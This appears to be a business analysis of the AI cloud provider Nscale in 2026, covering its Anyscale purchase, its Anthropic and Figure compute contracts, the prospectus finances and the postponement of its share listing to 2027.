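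### Free software and engineers who can leave

Patience doubts that Anyscale gives Nscale a lasting advantage, because anyone can run Ray on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. But he thinks Nscale is right not to restrict Ray, since that would alienate the developers who made it valuable. Anyscale thinks Ray is worth more as a standard if it stays "fully open, neutral, and portable", and expects to invest more in it under Nscale than it did before.

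An open standard helps a new cloud because a program written for Ray on Amazon's machines needs little rewriting to run on Nscale's, but customers can move it away again just as easily. BTW Media argues that customers become attached to a platform through the monitoring, access rules and recovery procedures they build around it, which they have to retest if they switch. That is a fair description of why companies stay with Anyscale's paid service when Ray is free. But they are attached to Anyscale, not to Nscale's GPUs, and as long as Anyscale runs on every large cloud, Nscale has to compete to run their work on its GPUs through price and availability.

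Anyscale also competes with free software by offering a faster proprietary engine, which it claims needs no changes to customers' code. Nscale would own that engine outright. How long it stays valuable depends on how quickly volunteers and competitors improve the free version.

Patience thinks the engineers are the main thing Nscale is buying, and he lists their departure among the risks. Much of what they know about keeping Ray running for demanding customers comes from years of fixing faults and isn't written down in the code. If they left, they could also compete with Anyscale unusually easily. Engineers who leave most software companies have to start from nothing, but these could start building a new service on Ray the next day, though without Anyscale's private additions. California, where Anyscale is based, voids most contracts that would stop them, except those with owners who sell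 their business.

The companies say that the entire team will join Nscale and that they will hire more people once the purchase closes, but any of the team's 200 members could decide to leave. In July neither company disclosed whether employees would receive bonuses for staying, who would lead the combined engineering group or when the first joint product would appear. Technology companies often encourage employees to stay by giving them shares over several years. The strength of that incentive at Nscale would depend on how well its listing went.

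Keeping the Anyscale brand may help with this problem for a while. Engineers who wanted to work on an open-source project for every cloud can keep doing so, at least at first, under the same name and for the same customers. But BTW Media notes that the less Nscale changes at Anyscale, the less it gains from owning it.

### Anyscale's neutrality between clouds

Until the deal, Anyscale could promise impartiality fairly easily because it owned no data centres. It charged for software and earned nothing extra if a customer chose Google over Amazon. Under Nscale's ownership, it has a sister business that loses money on every idle GPU. The Energy Mag suggests that staying neutral may matter to Anyscale because its product is meant to work across different providers.

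Anyscale promised that its platform would "continue to run across all major cloud providers" after the sale and called portability "core" to its plans. That wording certainly covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it is less clear whether it covers CoreWeave or Nebius, which compete with Nscale for the same customers and have more to lose if Nscale owns Anyscale.

BTW Media suggests that Anyscale could keep working with every cloud but favour Nscale with lower prices, quicker support or earlier access to new features. In July the companies published no commitment to equal features and no rules for where the software would run each job. Customers could check for favouritism by comparing when new features reach Azure and Nscale, and what the same job costs on each.

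Anyscale operates the control plane for its customers' clusters, so it can presumably tell how many GPUs a company uses, on whose cloud, and when the company runs short. That information would be very useful to Nscale's sales staff in deciding which customers to call, so competing clouds might hesitate to support Anyscale's product. Patience lists other providers pulling back among the things to watch for. The companies could reduce the concern by barring Nscale's sales staff from the records, but they haven't announced that they will.

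Nscale has good commercial reasons to keep the promise. Anyscale's existing revenue came from customers on other companies' machines, because its service was not yet available on Nscale's platform. If Nscale made the software worse on Amazon or Google, it would risk the business it had just agreed to buy, and those customers could switch to Ray, which is free. Nscale would gain GPU rentals only from customers who moved to its platform, and it had few GPUs to spare.

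Microsoft's position is the most awkward. It was Nscale's largest customer when the companies announced the deal. It also contributes engineers to Ray and has sold Anyscale's service since announcing an Azure version in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The public preview opened in June 2026, and within two months Anyscale had agreed to join Nscale, which wants to rent GPUs to the same developers. Microsoft earns money from the Azure machines that Anyscale's customers use, so it has reason to keep selling the service while they stay on Azure. If Nscale began to draw them away, Microsoft could build its own managed service on Ray, as Google and Databricks have done.

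Neither company addressed this conflict when it announced the sale. Anyscale mentioned Microsoft as a contributor to Ray but left out the Azure service. Still, Microsoft had ordered most of Nscale's GPUs, so Nscale had a strong reason not to annoy it. That probably protects Anyscale's users on Azure better than the public promise does, but users on Amazon's cloud have no such protection. Some of the Azure users may already be running on Nscale's hardware, since Microsoft rents capacity from Nscale and sells it under its own name. Nscale would receive the same rent for those machines whether or not anyone ran Anyscale on them.

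## August and September 2026: the Anthropic contract and the prospectus

Less than four weeks after agreeing to buy Anyscale, Nscale signed its largest contract, to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models. No buyer of managed software could match the scale of the deal. On 18 September Nscale published the prospectus for its share sale, which gave figures for its losses and its reliance on two customers.

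### The Anthropic contract

On 26 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic would spend $45 billion over six years at Monarch, Nscale's campus in West Virginia. The $45 billion is rounded from the prospectus's figure of up to $44.6 billion. Deutscher reports that the money buys about 460 megawatts of capacity. Nscale plans to install Nvidia's Rubin chips at Monarch and to open the first building at the end of 2027.

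The contract is worth about $7.4 billion a year, or $16 million per megawatt. Microsoft's first contract in Narvik is worth about $11.5 million per megawatt, if its 52,000 chips draw the roughly two kilowatts each that SemiAnalysis assumes. Anthropic is therefore paying about 40% more per megawatt. Some of the difference probably covers newer, more expensive chips, and some reflects tighter capacity since 2025.

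Anthropic also obtained rights to the next two buildings on the campus. ServerNews reports that it exercised the first right on 29 September, giving the companies 60 days to negotiate an agreement for Building 2. Once they sign it, Anthropic has 15 working days to claim Building 3, followed by another 60 days of talks. The three buildings are probably about the same size, since the planned total of 1.35 gigawatts is roughly three times 460 megawatts.

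Anthropic may also gain the right to end the contract without owing anything if Nscale doesn't supply the GPUs on time, even if Nscale's own suppliers caused the delay. To keep Anthropic as a customer, Nscale has to complete a gas-fired power station and a very large building, then fill the building with new chips. In September it had no committed financing for the work.

Nscale had first offered the same capacity to Microsoft and Google, according to the news site Semafor. A summary on the Japanese technology site TechFeed says Microsoft withdrew over the summer after reviewing its data-centre plans, and Google declined after re-examining its capital spending. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) also says both companies turned the capacity down, but it relies on Semafor too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

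The evidence for Microsoft's part in it is better. Microsoft's March letter of intent with Nscale was for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, the full capacity of the three planned buildings. By the end of August Anthropic had the first building and rights to the other two, so Microsoft had not turned its letter into a contract for all of that capacity. Semafor is the only source for Google's part, which is plausible because Google was already planning to take over capacity that OpenAI had given up in Britain.

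The change of customer also matters to lenders because Microsoft has one of the best credit ratings in the world, while Anthropic is a young company that has yet to show it can pay one supplier $7.4 billion a year into the 2030s.

### Figure, a customer in which Nscale takes a stake

At about the same time, Nscale made a deal with Figure AI, a humanoid robot startup. According to Deutscher, Figure committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs, and Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026) reports the rental only as Figure's stated intention.

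The stake makes the contract harder to value. If Nscale pays cash for the shares, Figure can use that cash to pay its rent, and some of Nscale's revenue will be its own money coming back. If Nscale accepts shares in place of rent, it will need other money to pay for the chips. If Figure fails, Nscale would lose both a tenant and an investment.

ServerNews reports that Nvidia, which has invested in Nscale and supplies its chips, also has a $1.2 billion contract to rent capacity from it. Like Nvidia's investment, the contract is weak evidence of demand from companies with no other interest in Nscale.

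Figure is the sort of customer Nscale had in mind when it agreed to buy Anyscale, because Ray is well suited to training robots. If Figure used Anyscale's software on those GPUs, the deal would be an early example of Nscale selling both together, but neither company has announced that Figure will do so.

### From $51 billion to $103.4 billion

Nscale's contracted revenue doubled in August. The early-August figures below come from The Next Web and the later ones from the prospectus.

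| | Early August | 31 August | Increase | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | $51 billion | $103.4 billion | $52.4 billion | $44.6 billion |
| Capacity, running or contracted | 831 MW | 1,370 MW | 539 MW | 460 MW |
| GPUs, running or contracted | 289,000 | 461,000 | 172,000 | not disclosed |

Only about 55 of Nscale's 831 megawatts were running, so the larger figure must include contracted capacity, although The Next Web described it as Nscale's capacity "today". The 461,000 GPUs include the 25,000 already installed, although Deutscher counts the 461,000 as additional.

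Anthropic accounts for 85% of the increase in both contract value and megawatts. If it also accounts for 85% of the added GPUs, it will get about 147,000, leaving 25,000 for all other new contracts. The total can then include at most a quarter of Figure's 100,000 GPUs. At $4.00 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs would bring in $17.5 billion over five years, more than twice the roughly $7.8 billion increase in contracts with customers other than Anthropic. Nscale has apparently counted only a small, firm part of the Figure deal, or none of it.

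Other reported totals for Nscale's contracts refer to different dates or exclude some contracts. The total was $38.0 billion at the end of 2025 and $105.8 billion in mid-November 2026, according to Dina. ServerNews gives $101 billion for August, which is the $103.4 billion minus $2.6 billion of contracts that were already active. Excluding Anthropic as well leaves about $56.4 billion. The "$51bn US IPO" in The Next Web's August headline also refers to contracts; Nscale hoped to raise only about $3 billion from the share sale.

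The contracts last 5.7 years on average, according to the news site Forkast. Dividing $103.4 billion by 5.7 gives $18.1 billion a year, the same figure Nscale showed potential investors. Nscale called the figure illustrative, and TechFeed stresses that it isn't a forecast.

The division would give actual yearly revenue only if all the contracts started and ended together. Suppose a company has two five-year contracts of $50 billion each, and the second starts two years after the first. The same method gives $20 billion a year, but the company earns $10 billion in each of the first two years, $20 billion in each of the next three and $10 billion in each of the last two. Nscale's contracts also start at different times, and the Anthropic contract will bring in little or nothing before 2028. Nscale would reach $18.1 billion only if it finished every building on time and the early contracts were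 still running when the last one started. Even then, its revenue would be well below the $30 billion forecast for 2027 in the documents Goldman Sachs prepared.

Nscale also showed investors an adjusted profit of about $13.6 billion a year, or 75% of revenue. Adjusted profit usually leaves out depreciation and interest, which are among the largest costs of renting out GPUs. At The Information's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, servers for 1.37 gigawatts would cost about $69 billion, or $11.4 billion a year if depreciated over six years. If Nscale borrowed 70% of the money at 6%, it would also owe $2.9 billion in interest in the first year. Together, these costs would be more than the entire adjusted profit. This is a rough estimate, and interest would fall as Nscale repaid the loans, but shareholders would keep less than 75% of revenue.

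### Revenue and losses in the prospectus

Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September that it had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol NSCL, but left the price and number of shares blank. Rijo notes that Nscale presented two years of audited accounts instead of three, which American rules allow for smaller companies.

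Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, up from $10.4 million a year earlier. The percentage in the headline of Holloway (2026), *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*, is so large mostly because the starting figure was tiny. New GPUs in Portugal and Norway produced much of the growth. Revenue was about $37 million in the first quarter, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, which leaves about $104 million for the second. Preliminary figures in an amended prospectus imply about $167 million for the third. Nscale was adding more than $60 million of revenue each quarter, while $18.1 billion a year would require $4.5 billion a quarter.

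Nscale was still spending more to provide its services than customers paid for them. The costs in the next table are those of providing the services, excluding depreciation. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

| Period | Revenue | Cost of services | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.1 million | $12.8 million | $0.67 |
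| First half of 2025 | $10.4 million | $7.8 million | $0.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | $22.6 million | $37.8 million | $1.67 |
| First half of 2026 | $140.6 million | $189.6 million | $1.35 |

The jump in late 2025 probably came from paying for rented space and staff before the chips there started to earn money. Nscale expects its margins to rise and then settle once the contracted systems are in full use. It reasons that costs such as design will barely increase as it adds capacity, ServerNews reports. The improvement from $1.67 to $1.35 is consistent with that, and Nscale covered these costs in 2024, when it was much smaller. But depreciation will increase with every new GPU, so a better figure in this table wouldn't by itself make the company profitable.

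That argument for higher margins depends on fuller data centres, with no contribution from software. The accounts for the first half end a month before the Anyscale agreement, so they include none of Anyscale's revenue or costs. Nscale spent $51.3 million on "product and technology" in those six months, up from $7.9 million a year earlier. If each of Anyscale's 200 employees costs $300,000 a year, which may be low for AI engineers, they will add about $30 million to Nscale's costs every half-year. Anyscale's sales would have to cover that before the purchase improved Nscale's margins.

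The net loss for the first half was $1.02 billion, compared with $368.9 million a year earlier. The cost of services and spending on product and technology exceeded revenue by only about $100 million. Much of the rest of the loss probably had nothing to do with running data centres. For the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) gives an operating loss of $837.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion, so about half of the net loss came from outside the company's operations, compared with 84% in the same months of 2025.

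Interest can't explain this, because Nscale owed only $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million in June 2026. The most likely cause is the accounting treatment of securities that turn into shares, such as the SAFE of 2025. If an investor pays $100 million for shares that Nscale will issue later, and those shares are worth $200 million when it issues them, Nscale may have to record a $100 million loss even though it has paid no cash. Its valuation rose almost fivefold between September 2025 and March 2026, so such losses could easily be large. They would be much less worrying than the operating loss, which was 12 times as large as in the first nine months of 2025.

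### How far Anyscale could reduce the dependence

Anthropic's $44.6 billion is 43% of the $103.4 billion total, and Microsoft's contracts are another 42%. All other customers account for about $15 billion. Microsoft's share was roughly 86% at the start of August, so the Anthropic contract halved Nscale's dependence on Microsoft in a month. But Anthropic and Microsoft together now make up about the same share that Microsoft had alone.

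To bring Anthropic's $44.6 billion down to 30% of its contracts, Nscale would need a total of $148.7 billion. It would have to sign another $45.3 billion with other customers, three times everything it had sold to companies other than Microsoft and Anthropic. Microsoft's share would also fall to about 30% if none of the new contracts were with Microsoft.

Even at Dynamic Business's estimate of $100 million a year, 5.7 years of Anyscale's revenue would lower Anthropic's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. To supply the $45.3 billion by itself over that period, Anyscale would need almost $8 billion a year, 79 times that estimate. Even if it kept up its latest quarterly growth rate of just over 70%, it would take more than two years to reach that level.

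Nscale could gain much more by renting GPUs to Anyscale's customers. If they spent ten dollars on GPUs for every dollar on the software, and all of them moved to Nscale, they would pay Nscale $1.1 billion a year, or about $6.3 billion over 5.7 years. That total is 14% of what Nscale needs, on assumptions very generous to the deal. Serving these customers would take about 28,500 GPUs at $4.00 an hour, more than Nscale had running in August.

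Contracted revenue is an imperfect measure of what Anyscale contributes, though, because a customer that pays month by month adds very little to the value of signed contracts, even if it stays for years. Its payments do count toward Nscale's revenue, so if Anyscale attracts smaller customers, the effect will appear there first. The largest customer's share of that revenue had already fallen to 52%. But once the Anthropic contract is fully running, it alone will bring in about 74 times as much revenue each year as the higher estimate for Anyscale.

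Anthropic could change these percentages far more than Anyscale can. If Anthropic took Building 2 at Monarch at the same size and price, its contracts would be worth $89.2 billion, or 60% of Nscale's new total of $148 billion. If it left because Nscale delivered late, the total would fall to $58.8 billion and Microsoft's share would rise to about 74%. Either outcome would leave Nscale more dependent on a single company than it was in September.

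### Borrowing before the listing

Nscale raised a lot of money in the weeks around the prospectus. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced two loans that it could draw in stages, one of up to $1.85 billion for Ward County, Texas, and one of up to $1.2 billion for Madison, North Carolina. Rating agencies rated both investment grade, meaning they considered repayment very likely. Ward County includes Barstow, the site of Nscale's large project for Microsoft.

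Nscale says both loans are mainly for GPUs and related equipment, although Deutscher writes that the Texas loan will build a 200-megawatt data centre. The Information's estimate implies that chips for 200 megawatts would cost about $10 billion, and the Texas loan covers less than a fifth of that. Nscale will have to find the rest, perhaps partly from customers who pay in advance.

In September Nscale also agreed to sell convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The Next Web had reported talks to raise up to $3.5 billion, with about $2 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion from a group led by Third Point, Daniel Loeb's hedge fund. Deutscher found $3.1 billion of notes in the prospectus, including at least $1 billion for Nvidia. A Next Web article that Dina cites gave the total as $3.36 billion.

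The $3.1 billion and $3.36 billion figures probably describe the same round. In November Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia had committed $2 billion of the "more than $3bn" that Nscale agreed in September, and that the first prospectus had disclosed only half of Nvidia's commitment. That leaves $1.1 billion or $1.36 billion for Third Point and the others, and either amount fits within the planned $1.5 billion. The $260 million difference could come from counting on different dates, or from selling the notes for less than Nscale has to repay. Nvidia's second $1 billion could instead have come on top of the $3.1 billion, for a total of $4.1 billion, but that fits Bloomberg's description less well.

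Nvidia could receive notes or non-voting shares for the second $1 billion, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia will be the only holder of Nscale's non-voting shares, so it can own more of the company without gaining more control.

Forkast reported that the Third Point notes would convert into shares at a discount of at least 10% to the price in the share sale, and at a valuation of no more than $30 billion. With a 15% discount, for example, an investor holding $100 million of notes would convert at a $17 billion valuation if Nscale listed at $20 billion, and would get shares worth about $118 million. If Nscale listed at $40 billion, the discount alone would give a valuation of $34 billion, so the $30 billion limit would apply and the shares would be worth about $133 million.

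The limit caps what investors pay if the price turns out to be high, but doesn't commit them to paying that much. If Nscale listed at $10 billion, they would still convert at a discount to that. Forkast is therefore wrong to conclude from the limit that Nscale's implied valuation had doubled since March, when investors valued it at $14.6 billion.

By 30 September, Nscale's total debt had risen to $5.52 billion, about 40 times the June figure. It held $3.58 billion in cash, so it had not yet spent much of what it had borrowed. A successful listing would turn many of the notes into shares and remove that part of the debt. Without a listing, there would be no share-sale price to set the conversion, and Nscale would have to agree on another price with the holders or eventually repay them.

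## October to December 2026: the postponed share listing

When Nscale published its prospectus in September, it planned to list its shares in New York before the end of the year. On 18 October, Dina relayed a Telegraph report that Microsoft had pulled out of the Loughton site. In *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, Wheatley (2026) saw the loss as a danger to the listing. The worry was reasonable because much of Nscale's contracted revenue came from Microsoft.

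Share prices then fell across the industry. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Investors doubted that AI companies could finance their data centres or earn enough from them. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of Nscale's listed competitors, fell sharply during November and had not recovered by early December, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Investors usually value a new listing by comparing it with similar listed companies, so these falls lowered the price Nscale could ask for its shares.

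On 10 November the Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering whether to delay the listing until 2027. Reuters repeated the story in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The $35 billion is a valuation of the whole company, not the amount Nscale hoped to raise.

Two days later, Nscale filed an amended prospectus that left the price range and number of shares blank, EconoTimes reported. The September version had the same blanks, so they are consistent with a delay but only weak evidence of one.

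### The hiring pause and the new date

In November Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told employees by email that the company would stop hiring for a few months, except for key positions, and would cut nonessential spending. 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees at the start of the year to about 1,100. The hiring pause mainly affects back-office jobs and exempts the people building data centres.

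The hiring pause can't save much compared with the cost of construction. If each of the 1,100 employees costs $200,000 a year, the payroll is $220 million a year, and the pause only stops it from growing. The pause is probably meant mainly to slow the growth of Nscale's losses before investors see the next accounts.

On 3 December the press reported that the listing had moved to 2027. People familiar with the plans said Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could still change and could even be earlier. 东方财富网 reports that the hiring pause is to last until the listing is complete.

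Nscale and its prospective investors also disagreed about the price. Management had hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. The investors' range was above March's $14.6 billion valuation, but that valuation didn't include Nscale's additions since then. The convertible notes it sold in September would add about $3.4 billion if they all became shares, and Anyscale would add about $1.65 billion if Nscale paid for it in shares, bringing the total to nearly $20 billion. On this rough calculation, investors were offering no more for the original business than in March, although its contracts had grown enormously. They apparently gave Nscale little credit for contracts it couldn't yet afford to fulfil.

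Waiting could therefore be worth a lot to the existing shareholders. To raise $3 billion, Nscale would have to sell about 9% of the company at a valuation of $35 billion, or 17% at $17.5 billion. But Nscale needs the money soon, and prices may not be better in March. By then, investors will probably also expect audited accounts for all of 2026, including the fourth-quarter losses.

### The $30 billion Nscale still has to raise

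Nscale needs at least $30 billion more in debt and equity to complete one data centre for Anthropic at Monarch. That amount is plausible because the servers for Anthropic's 460 megawatts would cost about $23 billion at The Information's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. That would leave $7 billion for the building, the cooling and the private power station.

Nscale wrote in the amended prospectus that it expected to pay for the work with outside financing and cash from its operations. Those operations are losing money, so nearly all the funding will have to come from outside. ServerNews reports that Nscale had discussed its needs with potential funders and believed it could raise the money in time, but had not signed any financing agreements.

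Nscale also wrote, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth", as Dina reported. Most fast-growing companies could write the same. More worryingly, Nscale wrote elsewhere in the prospectus in November that it would need more financing in 2027, after previously stating that its existing resources would last at least 12 months. Dobler (2026) also reported this need in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*. The most likely explanation is that Nscale's commitments for new sites had grown faster than its cash.

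Nscale can raise large sums without a listing. Its September round raised $3.36 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). It could probably stay private for some time if it built more slowly. But the Anthropic data centre needs about nine times what that round raised, and the round closed before AI shares fell.

The planned listing would supply only about a tenth of the $30 billion, and would help more by making the rest easier to borrow. A listed company publishes regular accounts, can sell more shares quickly if a project runs over budget, and has access to lenders who avoid private companies. If lenders covered the usual 70% to 80% of the cost, Nscale would still have to find $6 billion to $9 billion itself. Its September cash of $3.58 billion plus a $3 billion share sale would come to about $6.6 billion, which would be enough only if lenders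 covered at least 78% of the cost and Nscale spent none of the money on its other sites.

The interest rate matters just as much. Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year. If Nscale borrowed $21 billion, 70% of the total, and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over the six-year contract, it would need to have the usual 1.3 times its loan payments left after running costs.

| Interest rate | Nscale's yearly loan payments | Cash lenders would require each year | Most that Nscale could spend on running costs |
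|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $4.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $4.8 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 16% | $5.7 billion | $7.4 billion | almost nothing |

Nscale has shown investors an adjusted profit of 75% of revenue, which implies running costs of about $1.9 billion a year on this contract. The project would just satisfy the lenders at 6% interest, but not at 10%. Some of CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 16% in November. These calculations are only illustrative, and Nscale could improve the results with a longer loan, more money from shareholders or an advance payment from Anthropic.

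Nscale could also borrow more cheaply if a stronger company guaranteed the debt. ServerNews reported that Nvidia was discussing credit guarantees for Nscale's deal with Anthropic. But Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus. According to Dina, investors and startup founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals after he left. The Information reported that Nscale's deal depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace. Nvidia would be hard for Nscale to replace because it is already Nscale's supplier, shareholder, lender and customer.

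### When Anthropic may end the contract

东方财富网 reports that Anthropic can end the Monarch contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or delivers late. ServerNews mentions only late delivery. The financing condition could take effect long before the first building is due to open at the end of 2027.

This makes the project harder to finance, because Nscale needs loans to keep the contract that is the main reason for anyone to lend. If a bank lends early and Nscale doesn't find the rest of the money, Anthropic could leave and the bank would be left with a claim on an unfinished data centre. Lenders can reduce that risk by all committing at the same time, or by paying out the loans in stages as Nscale completes the work.

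The 60 days that Anthropic and Nscale had to negotiate over Building 2 ended on 28 November. If they agree on a second building of similar size, Nscale will have to find about another $30 billion.

Lenders will also look at how well Nscale has met its earlier deadlines. Nscale has already lost Microsoft as a tenant at Loughton because of delays, if the Telegraph is right. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the postponed listing to construction obstacles in Britain and Norway and to weaker investor confidence. Norwegian delays would be especially serious if they affected Narvik, where Microsoft has ordered tens of thousands of GPUs.

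Nscale finished some projects during the autumn. Between the end of August and mid-November, it doubled its number of working GPUs, and the value of its active contracts rose from about $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion. This suggests that it can install chips quickly once it has a building and power, but at Monarch it has to provide both itself.

### The status of the Anyscale purchase

As of early December, neither Nscale nor Anyscale appears to have announced that the purchase has closed. The last confirmed step was the definitive agreement that Nscale announced on 30 July, which was subject to regulatory approval. The companies could still meet their original timetable by closing before the end of December.

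Private companies sometimes complete a purchase without announcing it immediately, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the deal hasn't closed. ServerNews' account of the amended prospectus covers Nscale's GPUs, contracts and talks with Anthropic but doesn't mention Anyscale, and this omission is weak evidence about whether the deal has closed.

The price and the form of payment are also unconfirmed. If the deal closes before the listing, Nscale will probably have to disclose both in its accounts, as CoreWeave did for Weights & Biases.

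The hiring pause complicates the plan for Anyscale, since the companies said in July that they would recruit more people after the purchase. Anyscale may still be able to hire engineers to work on Ray, because they could count as key staff and the pause is aimed mainly at other jobs. But a company cutting costs before a listing will probably look more closely at every new position.

### Paying with shares that have no market price

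CoreWeave's shares were already trading when it completed the purchase of Weights & Biases, so the sellers could look up their price. If Nscale is paying for Anyscale in shares, which is likely but unconfirmed, the two sides have to agree on a value themselves. They could use the $14.6 billion valuation from March, the $16 billion to $19 billion that investors suggested in the autumn, or the $30 billion or more that management wanted.

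Who bears the risk of a low valuation depends on how Nscale and Anyscale wrote the agreement. If Nscale promised shares worth $1.65 billion at closing, its existing shareholders bear the risk, because it would have to give Anyscale's owners about 5.5% of the company at a valuation of $30 billion, but 9.4% at $17.5 billion. If Nscale instead promised a fixed number of shares worth $1.65 billion in March, Anyscale's owners bear the risk. Those shares would be worth about $2.7 billion if Nscale listed at $30 billion, but about $1.4 billion at $17.5 billion. This assumes that the noteholders convert at a 10% discount and that Nscale sells no new shares in the listing.

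Anyscale's owners would also have to wait longer to sell. Rijo reports that Nscale expects its directors, its executives and nearly all holders of its securities to promise not to sell for 180 days after the listing. If Anyscale's owners have to make the same promise, they could sell from mid-September 2027 after a listing in mid-March, instead of from May after a listing in mid-November 2026.

The delay could encourage Anyscale's engineers to stay or to leave. Those who expect Nscale's shares to rise have a reason to stay until they can sell. Others may prefer a salary and shares from a company that is already listed, especially after seeing how far investors' valuation of Nscale was from management's.

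### Buildings and software compete for money

In its September prospectus, Nscale planned to use the listing proceeds for "general corporate purposes", including data centres, technology development, working capital and operating expenses. That wording lets management decide how much of the money to spend on software.

Cutting Anyscale's software team would save too little to help finish Monarch, and would damage the business Nscale had agreed to buy. Even $60 million a year in salaries would be only 0.2% of the $30 billion that Nscale needs for Anthropic.

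Providing GPUs for Anyscale's customers would cost far more. The Information's estimate implies about $100,000 per GPU, assuming each uses two kilowatts, so setting aside 5,000 new GPUs for short jobs would cost about $500 million. With a five-year contract from Microsoft, Nscale could probably borrow $350 million to $400 million of that. Without a long contract or a guarantee, it might have to buy most of the GPUs with its own cash, which it also needs for Monarch.

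Loughton could in principle house some of these GPUs, since Microsoft has reportedly given up its place there. But the site still needs power, and a data centre without a large tenant is hard to finance. Nscale could also wait for the contracts on its older GPUs to end and then offer those chips to Anyscale's customers. That would take less new money, but most of the contracts have years to run.

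Nscale could lose a $44.6 billion contract if it misses the deadlines at Monarch. It has promised only that Anyscale's software will become available on its machines "over time", so if money is short, Nscale will probably build for Anthropic first. In the meantime, Anyscale can keep selling its software on other companies' clouds without using Nscale's GPUs.
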